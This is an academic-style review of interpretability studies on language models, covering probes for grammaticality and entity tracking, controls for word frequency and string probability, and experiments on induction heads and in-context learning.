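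Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes on ordinary sentences and on copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in three English benchmarks better than string probability did. They were worse than string probability at separating plausible sentences from grammatical but implausible ones. A probe that only read probability should have performed about as well as string probability on both tasks. The rank correlation between probe scores and log-probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and benchmark.

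This is good evidence, but the training data did not remove the confound, because inserting random words makes a sentence improbable as well as ungrammatical. The probe could also have used information about probability, since a separate linear probe on the last token's activations explained 51 to 68 per cent of the variation in average log-probability per token.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, removed the correlation between the two properties from the training data. Their probe separately averages the activations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then classifies a new sentence by where its activations fall along the line between the two averages. They tested 25 models on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of sentence pairs in which one small change makes a sentence ungrammatical, and on a second collection of similar tests.

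For each test set, they trained three probes on sentences from the other sets.

1. The baseline probe used sentences chosen without regard to probability.
2. The "favour" probe used grammatical sentences from the most probable fifth and ungrammatical sentences from the least probable fifth.
3. The "counter" probe used the reverse: improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones.

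A probe that relied only on probability would learn the link backwards from the counter data and should score at chance or below on new sentences. But the largest average drop for any model was 3.19 percentage points, and some models improved by up to 6.12. The favour data, which strengthened the link, should have helped such a probe, but changed scores by only −2.61 to +1.53 points.

The probes passed this test in all but the smallest models, where the counter data caused some to fail. The test would be more convincing with a positive control showing that the same choice of sentences misleads a probe known to track probability. Without one, it remains possible that the selected sentences differed mainly in length or construction, and the probe could ignore those differences for some other reason.

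Other controls support the same conclusion. A real probe had to beat probes trained with shuffled labels by at least 5 points. Probes at the word just before the error scored close to the shuffled-label probes, as expected, because the sentence is still acceptable at that point. When Li and Kim trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones, accuracy fell by about 1 point on average.

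In the five models where the signal was strongest, successful probes classified about 67 per cent of English sentences correctly, against 50 per cent for guessing. Probes trained on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook succeeded on only 13 per cent of the BLiMP sets in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94 per cent in the largest, which has 14 billion. So the activations of larger models contain a direction for grammaticality that string probability can't explain, but it still misclassifies many individual sentences.

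### Rare words in grammatical tests

Word frequency affects string probability, and most grammar benchmarks use common words. A model might prefer the grammatical sentence in each pair only because it has seen similar word combinations many times. For *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt all 67 sets of BLiMP with nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands. Each band has 1,000 pairs per set, and each pair keeps BLiMP's grammatical contrast.

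They tested seven base models with about 7 to 72 billion parameters on the pairs, counting how often a model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They also looked up combinations such as a verb and its object in COCA, a large corpus of American English.

| Frequency band | Occurrences per million words | Word combinations absent from COCA (%) | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
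| Common | 3.2 to 316 | 17.7 | 77.5 |
| Rare | 0.25 to 1.6 | 71.3 | 76.9 |
| Very rare | 0.016 to 0.16 | 86.3 | 76.0 |

Rare words made both sentences in a pair much less probable, but by similar amounts. Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.6 points from the common band to the very rare band, depending on the model. Familiar word combinations were almost absent from the very rare band, so they can't explain most of the models' success.

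Changes in some constructions were much larger than the average. Accuracy fell by 14 points in one test of the passive, where the model has to know that people can be "lauded" but not "toiled". It fell by nearly 10 points in a test of reflexive pronouns, where the model has to know the gender of nouns such as "widower". Both tests depend on facts about individual words, which a model has few chances to learn if the words are rare.

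Accuracy on subject-verb agreement mostly held steady, because a word's ending usually shows its number. In one agreement test with a distracting noun, accuracy rose by 9 points. White and Arase suggest that common words bring misleading associations, as in "the man bags", where "bags" could be a noun. But steady accuracy doesn't show that the same circuit handles agreement for both common and rare words.

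Part of the decline comes from confusing test sentences, and part from a real weakness in the models' knowledge of rare words. Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs, most of them from constructions where the models had got worse. For those constructions, they couldn't decide on 16 per cent of the pairs with common words and 33 per cent of those with very rare words. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two speakers had chosen the intended answer, the models' decline, measured by asking them whether each sentence was acceptable, shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

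The test method can affect a model's score on grammar more than word frequency does. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B chose the right sentence 59 per cent of the time when judged by string probability, and 88 per cent when asked whether each sentence was acceptable. Its string probabilities evidently depended on much besides grammar.

FreqBLiMP tests what models output, and White and Arase leave the effect of rare words on internal activations to future work. The obvious next step would be to run Li and Kim's probe on FreqBLiMP's three frequency bands, to see whether the direction for grammaticality is as stable as the models' preferences.

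### Labels matched for frequency

Probe experiments can control for frequency through the labels as well as the sentences. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for word meanings in Pythia-160M in *Learning to Read Out*. They probed the unembedding matrix, which turns vectors into token scores and has one row per token, to test whether the rows reveal which of 35 broad categories, such as nouns for animals, a word belongs to.

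He and colleagues trained each probe on two-thirds of the tokens and tested it on the rest, so memorising labels would not help. Frequency is a more serious problem. If animal nouns tend to be rare, a probe could find many of them by picking out the rows of rare tokens. They used three controls for frequency.

1. They trained a probe on frequency, length and other surface properties alone, without the rows.
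2. They replaced each category with random sets of tokens matched on those properties.
3. They sorted tokens into groups with similar properties and shuffled the category labels within each group.

The third control resembles Hewitt and Liang's random labels but is stricter. It shuffles labels within groups, which breaks their link to meaning but keeps their link to frequency. A probe that relied on frequency would do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

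Median accuracy on the real categories rose from 50 per cent before training, which is chance, to 87 per cent at the end. Early in training, surface properties alone predicted some categories well. From step 512, the rows predicted the typical category better than surface properties did, and 33 of the 35 categories beat at least 95 per cent of the random sets and of the shuffles. By step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, all 35 did. Having forms of the same word, such as "dog" and "Dog", in both the training and test sets could have made the test too easy, but keeping them in the same set lowered the final accuracy only to 84 per cent.

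These probes passed, but they detected knowledge about words outside any sentence. To test for grammar, He and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Pythia-6.9B to tell whether the subject of an unfinished sentence was singular or plural. They kept all prompts that shared a noun in the same set, either training or test, so the probe couldn't memorise which nouns were plural. A probe given only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance, while the probe on the activations was almost perfect by step 512 of the model's training. At that point the model still chose between verbs such as "is" and "are" at chance, so a test based on its output probabilities would have missed the information. The probe may have needed only a singular or plural marker carried forward from the noun, which is much less than a full analysis of the sentence.

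## Probes for the state of things described in a text

Tracking a situation takes more than remembering whether a noun was singular or plural. If a story puts a key in an empty drawer and later moves it to a bag, a reader has to combine the two events to know that the drawer is empty again. Some researchers have argued that language models keep an internal record of where things are and what has happened to them, and update it as the text proceeds. Two simpler explanations are that a model repeats what the text first said about each thing, or that it reacts to a single informative word.

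### Beakers of coloured liquid

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for a record of the described state in two transformers, BART and T5. The Alchemy dataset they used describes seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. They used a linear probe to predict the amount and colour of the liquid in each beaker after each instruction. The probe's input was the encoder's activations at the words that first described the beaker. These activations could hold information about later instructions because both models' encoders read text in both directions.

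The probe correctly identified the contents of 75.0 per cent of beakers with BART and 75.5 per cent with T5. Always answering with a beaker's initial contents would have scored 62.7 per cent. That baseline never got all seven beakers right, whereas the probe did 7.6 per cent of the time with BART and 14.3 per cent with T5. Li and colleagues concluded that the models represent situations and update them.

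Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalysed the result and found that most of the test cases were trivial. In some, the beaker still had its initial contents, so copying the first description gave the answer. In others, the beaker ended up empty, which an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" usually made clear regardless of what it had held before. These cases made up 87.6 per cent of the data. The probe got 86.8 per cent of them right, but 3.1 per cent of the rest.

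The original error analysis supports the same conclusion. With BART, the probe misjudged 13.3 per cent of unchanged beakers and 44.6 per cent of changed ones. Two-thirds of the changed beakers had ended up empty, so always answering "empty" would have beaten the probe's accuracy of about 55 per cent on them. Its wrong answers were always either the initial contents or "empty".

Li and colleagues also ran a causal test, in which they took the activations for a beaker emptied in one text and inserted them into another text, where a different beaker was empty. T5 then wrote instructions compatible with both beakers being empty 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with at most 37.9 per cent without the swap. But the first text always used an instruction to drain the beaker, and Kim and Schuster point out that the activations may have carried the effect of the word "drain" rather than a record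 of the beaker's contents.

A linear probe might be too weak to find the record. When Li and colleagues trained a full BART decoder on the same task, it got all seven beakers right 53.5 per cent of the time. However, a decoder that powerful might do some of the tracking itself. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B simple stories about people carrying objects between rooms, and tried to recover every object's location after each sentence. A linear probe got 42.0 per cent right. A decoder that linked its predictions from one sentence to the next, with a built-in rule that objects move with whoever is carrying them, got 98.1 per cent. When Liu replaced the model's activations with the input embeddings of the current sentence, which contain nothing about the rest of the story, the decoder got 98.5 per cent.

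### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster designed a test that avoids the weaknesses of Alchemy. A prompt lists the contents of seven numbered boxes, describes up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them, and asks what one box contains. The objects are assigned at random, so having learned that eggs often end up in bowls doesn't help. No operation empties a box regardless of its contents, as "drain" did in Alchemy. In one version, the test prompts share almost no words with the worked examples shown to the model. In another, some operations move "the contents" of a box without naming them.

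A shortened example shows how the first-stated value and the tracked value can differ:

"Box 1 contains the book, Box 2 contains the apple, Box 3 contains the key. Move the book from Box 1 to Box 3. Put the bell into Box 1. Move the key from Box 3 to Box 2."

| Box in the question | First-stated contents | Object last named with the box | All objects named with the box | Tracked contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
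| Box 1 | book | bell | book, bell | bell |
| Box 2 | apple | key | apple, key | apple, key |
| Box 3 | key | key | key, book | book |

Naming the latest object works for Box 1, and naming every object works for Box 2. Neither rule works for Box 3, where the key is both the first object and the last one mentioned. A probe or model that gets all three boxes right must at least combine several operations.

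Using random objects doesn't remove the trivial cases, since most operations leave most boxes unchanged and a model can get those boxes right by copying their initial description. Kim and Schuster therefore scored changed and unchanged boxes separately, and *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) makes a similar separation. In the 2023 tests, GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial description, but one GPT-3.5 model was still correct on more than a quarter of the boxes that had each undergone seven operations.

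### Written values and computed values

Probes on the boxes task recover the first-stated contents much better than the tracked contents. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, report probe scores of 0.54 to 0.87 for the first-stated contents and 0.00 to 0.29 for the tracked contents, but they give few details of the experiment. Their study is mostly about prompts that models answer wrongly, so the low scores may partly reflect states that the models never computed.

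*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) had earlier found a similar limit in a simpler task. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, added a stretch of random tokens, and asked for the action paired with one noun. The list stayed the same, and only the noun in the question changed. A probe that relied on which words were present, or which came last, would have been right one time in eight. The actual probes were right about half the time on average, so they had picked up the pairing itself. But when a later instruction changed the pairing, probe accuracy on the model's errors fell close to the baseline.

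Ravulapalli and Chadha used a surface-literal control to find out how much a probe can take from the wording of a prompt. The control measures how well a probe can read a value stated in the prompt, from the same position where another probe looks for a computed value. They ran it on CRUXEval-O, a test in which models predict what a short Python function returns. At the position of the answer, probes could read the function's given input from the activations at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance, but its computed output at only 2.7 to 5.1 times chance. If the correct answer also appears in the prompt, a probe may find it without the model having computed anything.

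The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. On other Python programs, the probes recovered a variable's final value 2.8 to 3.7 times as often as a random guess among all possible values, but only 0.9 to 1.2 times as often as a random guess among the values in the prompt.

The study includes a positive control to check that the probes can detect a computed value. Six models had to follow a variable through a Python program whose text did not contain the answer. When a model answered incorrectly, the probe still recovered the correct value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as the baseline, and it favoured that value over the most recent one. The method can therefore find a computed state, at least in code. However, the probe never outperformed the model's own token scores, and the value it recovered was the model's second choice in 29 to 41 per cent of cases.

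### Stories with made-up words

The best evidence for real tracking comes from what models predict. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short stories about someone tidying a room and moving objects between containers, then compared the probabilities a model gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation.

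A model could do well on such stories by associating keys with drawers, so some versions replaced the objects with pseudowords like "pothlard", and others with improbable objects such as a volcano or justice. The models assigned the pseudoword stories probabilities at least 10<sup>17</sup> times lower than those of the ordinary stories, yet accuracy changed by no more than 3 percentage points. Pythia's accuracy rose from 53.5 per cent with 70 million parameters to 89.6 per cent with 12 billion. The 410-million-parameter model matched people, who averaged 79.3 per cent under time limits.

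This rules out associations between particular objects and containers, but not simpler in-context rules. In one published example, the story moves a wallet from a bag to a box. The correct continuation takes it from the box and puts it in the bag. The incorrect one takes it from the bag and puts it in a basket, which the story never mentions. A bias toward repeating words from the story would favour the correct continuation without any tracking of the wallet's location, and replacing "wallet" with a pseudoword would not change this. The example for the simplest stories has the same problem, but the examples for the next level do not.

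The harder stories allow another shortcut. In the published examples, the answer is always the destination of the object's last move, so a model can look up that move and ignore everything else. This is still a fairly sophisticated use of the prompt, but it requires no running record. The boxes task makes this shortcut harder because it asks what a container holds, which can depend on several operations. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that tests of a model's output can't identify the algorithm behind it.

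### Gathering the context when the question comes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, investigated the algorithm models use on the boxes task. If a model updates a full record as it reads, its activations at the end of the prompt should reveal where every object is. If it works out the answer only after reading the question, they should reveal only the contents of the box named in the question.

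In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of any object mentioned in the prompt were less than 30 per cent accurate, with chance at about 12 per cent. Probes for whether an object was in the queried box were nearly 90 per cent accurate, with chance at about 50 per cent. The 90 per cent figure may overstate how well the probes work, because most of the objects in a prompt are in other boxes, so always answering "no" would also score well unless the test was balanced. The location result is more informative. Probing the operation sentences did not reveal updated box contents either.

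The model seems to gather all the relevant objects at once. If it instead applied the operations one by one in successive layers after reading the question, probes should find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues found no such order.

Removing an object is difficult for a model that works this way. Tang and colleagues found that the model marks a removed object with a "remove tag", which makes the object a less likely answer for every box, not just the one it came from. This shortcut gives the right answers on the original dataset because each object there occurs in only one box.

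They tested the explanation with prompts where it predicts mistakes. In one set, the hat is in Box 3, the prompt includes an instruction to remove the hat from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3. The instruction should have no effect, but CodeLlama-13B left out the hat in 84 per cent of these cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49 per cent. Erasing the tag from a single layer restored the missing object in 66 per cent of CodeLlama's failures and 59 per cent of Llama's. The harm from the shortcut varied with the model and the situation. When a prompt removed an object and then put it in another box, Llama omitted the object 1 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for CodeLlama.

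These models use a simpler in-context mechanism instead of a running record. They can combine a description with later operations, so they do more than repeat the first-stated contents. But they combine them when the question is asked, and they don't reliably account for the order of events or which box is involved.

### What a decodable state shows

A probe may decode a state that the model never computed or does not use. The remove tag is an example of unused information. Probes could read whether an object had left a box from both the object's token and the box number's token, and they were more accurate at the box number. But Tang and colleagues found that erasing this information made the model treat the object as still in the box only when they erased it at the object's token, not at the box number.

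In *Slot Machines* (2026), Bogdan and Lindsey found that when a text describes several characters, the tokens describing one character also contain decodable information about the previous one. The model used this information to work out who came after whom, but not to answer direct questions such as whether anyone in the story was tall.

Interventions can also support a probe's findings. In a version of the noun-and-action task, Ravulapalli and colleagues shifted a model's activations towards the answer the probe had decoded, without using the correct label. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average, and random shifts of the same size corrected far fewer errors. The later layers can evidently respond to the decoded information, though the unmodified model may rely on something else.

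A probe being right where the model is wrong does not show that the model "knew" the answer and failed to express it. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example with two possible answers, 0 and 1. Suppose the model always gives answer 0 a score of 0, and gives answer 1 a score of −1 when it is correct and −2 when it is not. The model always chooses 0. A probe could be right on every error, but no information has been lost on the way to the output, because the correct answer can be worked out from the scores. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, they found that a decoder reading the final activations had no detectable advantage on the model's errors over one reading its scores for the possible answers.

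## Induction heads and the falling loss later in a text

Language models predict the end of a long text better than its beginning, because by then they have more context to use. Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads produce most of this improvement in transformers of every size. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and several later experiments provide further evidence about the proposal.

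A model that favoured words already used in the text, known as a repetition prior, could show some of the same fall in loss, because more of the next words are repeats as a text goes on. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, found that about 60 per cent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, had appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token context.

### The in-context learning score

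A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token before seeing it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a model that is certain of the right token has a loss of zero. Olsson and colleagues defined the in-context learning score as

$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

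where $L_t$ is the average loss at the *t*-th token of a text. The score is negative when predictions improve, but people usually quote only the size of the fall. A fall of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The choice of positions was somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token the language and type of document are usually clear, and the test texts were 512 tokens long.

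In models with more than one layer, the fall in loss grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. It was nearly the same in a tiny two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The larger models predicted every position better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which this measure leaves out. Few-shot learning improves greatly with model size, so the fall in loss can't be a good measure of it.

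### Scoring attention heads

To find induction heads, Olsson and colleagues gave each attention head two scores on random tokens.

The prefix-matching score uses a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. At each token, an induction head should attend to whatever followed the same token in earlier copies, and the score is the average share of the head's attention that goes there. The copying score compares how much the head's output raises the logit of the attended token with how much it raises the logits of the other tokens in the sequence, on a scale from −1 to 1.

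The paper defines an induction head as any head that both copies tokens and attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. A plain copying head can have a high copying score, but it wouldn't be expected to show this attention pattern. The tests for both behaviours leave out the most common and least common tokens, so they would miss any difficulty with copying rare ones.

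### Six lines of evidence

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and carried out more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They gave six arguments.

1. Induction heads form in the same short window of training in which the in-context learning score jumps.
2. Changing the architecture to make induction easier moves the jump. In a "smeared key" model, each head's key is an adjustable mixture of the keys for the current and previous tokens, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models of this kind make the jump, while ordinary one-layer models never do. Two-layer models make it earlier than usual.
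3. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduces the score. In small models without MLP layers, almost all of the improvement seems to come from these heads.
4. Some induction heads also do more abstract work. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one attended to the matching word in a translation. Another dealt with lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. About 65 per cent of its attention went to earlier lines of the right type.
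5. In a small model, the weights show how the circuit works, and no other component seems able to account for the improvement.
6. Large and small models follow such similar curves during training that the mechanism is probably the same.

They also graded the evidence themselves, separating the claim that induction heads contribute something from the claim that they contribute most of the improvement.

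| Claim | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of the improvement | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "Medium" rating at the bottom right of the table may be too generous. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the large models and had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each, so two events could appear simultaneous when they were not. All the models trained on a given dataset also saw the same text in the same order. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that some other change in the same window, such as the model learning to combine heads from different layers, might cause both effects.

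The smeared-key models partly answer this objection. A one-layer model can't combine heads from different layers, yet it showed the jump once its heads had access to the previous token. The ordinary one-layer models are also a good control for a repetition prior, because they have copying heads but never show the jump. So in small models, plain repetition is not enough to explain the jump.

In ablation experiments, a higher score can come from a worse model. Removing most of the other heads raised the score, apparently because the damaged models could then make some ordinary predictions only with help from the context.

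Olsson and colleagues also looked at individual predictions in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. After the jump, the model was better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head should make this mistake, but so would an in-context unigram model, because "Dursley" was also much more common than "Potter" in the passage.

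### What repeated random tokens control for

The standard test for induction is a sequence of random tokens repeated once. The tokens are random to remove the corpus bigrams that guide copying heads in natural text, since no random token is a plausible successor to any other.

The test leaves the repetition prior in place, because every token in the second copy has already appeared in the first. Suppose a sequence has 50 distinct tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The table gives the average loss and accuracy on the second copy for models that use different amounts of information.

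| What the model uses | Average loss (nats) | Share of the possible drop (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all 50,000 tokens are equally likely | ln 50,000 = 10.8 | 0 | 0.002 |
| The next token is one of the 50 | ln 50 = 3.9 | 64 | 2 |
| It is also not one that has already appeared twice | 3.0 | 73 | 9 |
| The token that followed the current token last time | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The third row comes from averaging the logarithms of the whole numbers from 50 down to 1, as the model rules out each token after its second appearance.

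A model can achieve nearly two-thirds of the possible drop in loss just by predicting that tokens will recur. A model whose loss on the second copy falls from 10.8 to 4 nats could therefore have no induction heads. Accuracy is a much better measure, since a model relying only on recurrence would be right about one time in 50. Shuffling the second copy would be another control, because induction would then fail while a repetition prior would do just as well as before.

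The prefix-matching score has the same advantage as accuracy. A head that only attended to words it could repeat would spread its attention over the whole sequence, with about 2 per cent on each of the 50 tokens, while an ideal induction head would put all of it on one token. If the copies always have the same length, a head that always attended a fixed distance back would also score highly, but varying the length would prevent this.

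Even a high score on random tokens can't show how much a head contributes to predicting ordinary text. Measuring that requires ablations or other interventions on ordinary text.

### The circuit on natural text

The basic account of induction assumes that an induction head's query depends on the current token, its key on the token before the attended one, and the copied content on the attended token itself. Researchers can test such assumptions with causal scrubbing. They run the model, but wherever the assumptions imply that an internal activation shouldn't matter, they replace it with one from an unrelated text. If the assumptions are right, the loss should stay the same.

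Researchers applied this method to a two-layer model without MLP layers. They measured the loss only after tokens for which induction usually predicts the next token better than corpus bigrams do. Replacing the whole output of the two induction heads raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 nats. The share of this 0.053-nat difference that a hypothesis recovers measures how much of the heads' effect on the loss it explains.

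The basic account recovered 35 per cent. Tested alone, its assumption about the copied content recovered 90 per cent, the one about the key 79, and the one about the query only 51. The heads evidently used more context to determine where they attend than the basic account assumed. Letting the query and key depend on the last three tokens, and describing what the first layer adds more realistically, raised the combined figure to 76 per cent. Allowing for first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token raised it to 86.

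Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, reported a similar test on other small models in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their results. Replacing an induction head's attention with exact matching of the current token recovered about 65 per cent of the loss caused by removing the head. Adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10 per cent. These percentages cannot be compared with those from causal scrubbing, which constrained much more of the computation, but both tests showed that matching one token was too simple an explanation.

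These results support the claim that induction heads help to predict natural text, at least in small models, but they weaken the textbook description of how the heads work. Most of what that description omits is a richer use of context, such as matching a longer phrase, so the omission doesn't support a repetition prior, which ignores what came before a word.

### Removing heads in few-shot tasks

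Olsson and colleagues measured loss, but many people took their claim to be about few-shot learning. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) tested the few-shot claim directly in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Crosbie and Shutova ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and removed the top 1 or 3 per cent by replacing each head's output with its average output on other text. For comparison, they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

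In one set of tasks, the model had to learn from examples to label strings of letters "Foo" if they followed a pattern and "Bar" if they were random. In another, it had to label pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) differently from pairs such as "couch soldier" (a piece of furniture and a profession). The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples when Crosbie and Shutova intervened on 3 per cent of its heads.

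| Task | Full model (%) | Induction heads removed (%) | Induction attention blocked (%) | Random heads removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters, as in "X H X H" | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Repeated last letter, as in "V D D D" | 91.5 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Mirrored letters, as in "X B V B X" | 80.4 | 50.7 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Categories of word pairs | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |

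A repetition prior can't explain these results. Both labels appear equally often in the prompt, so favouring repeated words would make both more likely and leave the model at chance. Without the induction heads, accuracy on the letter tasks was about at chance, 50 per cent.

For the blocked-attention column, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but prevented them from attending to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. On alternating letters, this did 82 per cent as much damage as removing the heads. Most of the heads' contribution therefore came from the attention pattern that defines induction. In the word-pair task, no example had the same fruit and a different animal, so the heads must have matched categories and not just words.

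Crosbie and Shutova report that removing the induction heads brought few-shot accuracy on ordinary language tasks close to the accuracy without any examples. This is better evidence about large models than Olsson and colleagues had. But in the pattern tasks, the right answer is always a label already in the prompt, so the model needs to choose which label to copy, and induction heads should be good at that.

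Few-shot learning can also produce answers that the prompt doesn't contain. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model must supply "Cairo" from its training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, call such tasks abstractive, and tasks whose answer is in the prompt extractive. They report that Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found function vector heads, which trigger a task such as naming capitals, to be more important than induction heads for few-shot performance.

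Yin and Steinhardt also found signs that some heads start as induction heads and become function vector heads later in training. This could explain part of the apparent disagreement, because removing a head for its high prefix-matching score would also damage any function vector role it had. They also found that, in fully trained models, the drop in loss between early and late tokens (the in-context learning score) depends heavily on induction heads but correlates poorly with few-shot performance. Induction heads could therefore account for most of this score without accounting for most few-shot learning.

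### Training that does not reward induction

Ablation can't show whether a model needed induction heads to learn something else. Şahin and colleagues tested this with Hapax, a training method that removes the incentive to form induction heads by leaving out the loss on any token that an exact bigram match would predict.

In "the cat sat, the dog ran, the cat sat", the second "cat" and the second "sat" each follow the same word as before. Hapax would leave the model's predictions of both out of the training loss, but it would still include the prediction of a repeated word that comes after a different word. A repetition prior therefore still helps during training, but exact induction does not.

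Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text, one normally and one with Hapax, which ignored 31.7 per cent of the tokens. The random-token scores in the table are from step 5,000 of training, and the task scores are from the final step, 19,900.

| Measure | Normal training | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on repeated random tokens (%) | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| Heads that ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
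| Accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks (%) | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Accuracy when no example has the right answer as its label (%) | 15.1 | 22.1 |

A third model ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, and scored 93.5 per cent on repeated random tokens. Hapax therefore reduced copying because of which tokens it ignored, not how many.

The model with much weaker induction did nearly as well on the abstractive tasks. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance, and a model can succeed by repeating it. The last row of the table shows the results after controlling for this. The normal model's accuracy on the three tasks with whole sentences as input fell from 39.2 to 4.7 per cent, so much of what looked like learning those tasks was copying a label.

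The same control probably makes Hapax look better than it is. Hapax leaves a prediction out of the loss when a repeated token has the same successor as before, but includes it when the successor is new. The model therefore trains on cases where induction fails but not on those where it succeeds, which encourages it to avoid copying. Its ability to repeat natural text declined during training, and its accuracy on the abstractive tasks rose when the right answer was missing from the examples. Avoiding words from the prompt helps when the right answer is never among them, so the comparison of 22.1 with 15.1 per cent is not good evidence that weakening induction improves few-shot learning.

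The timing is more informative. With the right answer excluded, both models began to succeed on abstractive tasks at about the same point in training, although the Hapax model had no sudden rise in induction heads. Abstractive learning evidently does not require such a rise. This weakens the first of the 2022 arguments if "in-context learning" includes few-shot tasks.

The Hapax results support the original claim about the in-context learning score. Over all text, the score improved suddenly in the normal model and got worse in the Hapax model. Şahin and colleagues then recomputed it on texts in which induction could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The normal model's sudden improvement disappeared, and the difference between the two models was no longer statistically significant. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed apparently happened because the model learned to copy.

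Hapax weakened induction without eliminating it. A stricter version also excluded tokens that only resembled an earlier match, such as "National" with and without a leading space, which brought the excluded share of the training text to 52.5 per cent. It reduced accuracy on repeated random tokens by 89 per cent relative to normal training, compared with 66 per cent for ordinary Hapax. Its results on the abstractive tasks were more mixed. It was worse than the normal model on 17 of the 24 tasks with a significant difference, but better on 16 of 26 when the examples excluded the right answer. Accuracy was low throughout, at only 4 to 6 per cent on translation, so these results don't show how larger models learn harder tasks.

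The experiment also shows that a head with a high prefix-matching score doesn't necessarily promote the token it attends to. Of the ten heads with the highest scores in the Hapax model, six made that token less likely, compared with two in the normal model. Some prefix matching may also arise by accident. When Şahin and colleagues put activations from an early layer of a partly trained model into an untrained one, the highest prefix-matching score in its later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Those activations contained information about previous tokens, which models probably need for other purposes, such as assembling words from several tokens.

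### Adding practice at copying

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, extra training on induction might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with a method called Bi-Induct. During training, they inserted snippets between natural texts. Each snippet consisted of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. Snippets preceded half of the texts at the start of training, and this proportion fell steadily to zero. Other models received snippets with the second copy reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. All models of a given size were trained with the same amount of computation, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

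On 14 standard benchmarks with a few examples in the prompt, the snippets made almost no difference. At one billion parameters, the best Bi-Induct model averaged 24.3 per cent, and the model trained only on natural text averaged 24.2 per cent. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the models performed similarly at the two smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly better at one billion parameters.

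Sabry and Belz conclude that encouraging a mechanism to appear does not make the model depend on it. Their results at 130 million and 500 million parameters are consistent with this, since Bi-Induct produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers, without improving few-shot performance. At the largest size, however, the natural-text model had 12 heads with positive induction scores, against 6 in the best Bi-Induct model, and its strongest heads appeared in earlier layers. It was also the better few-shot learner, as expected from the 2022 claim. Because Bi-Induct did not strengthen induction at that size, the experiment could not test whether stronger induction would have helped.

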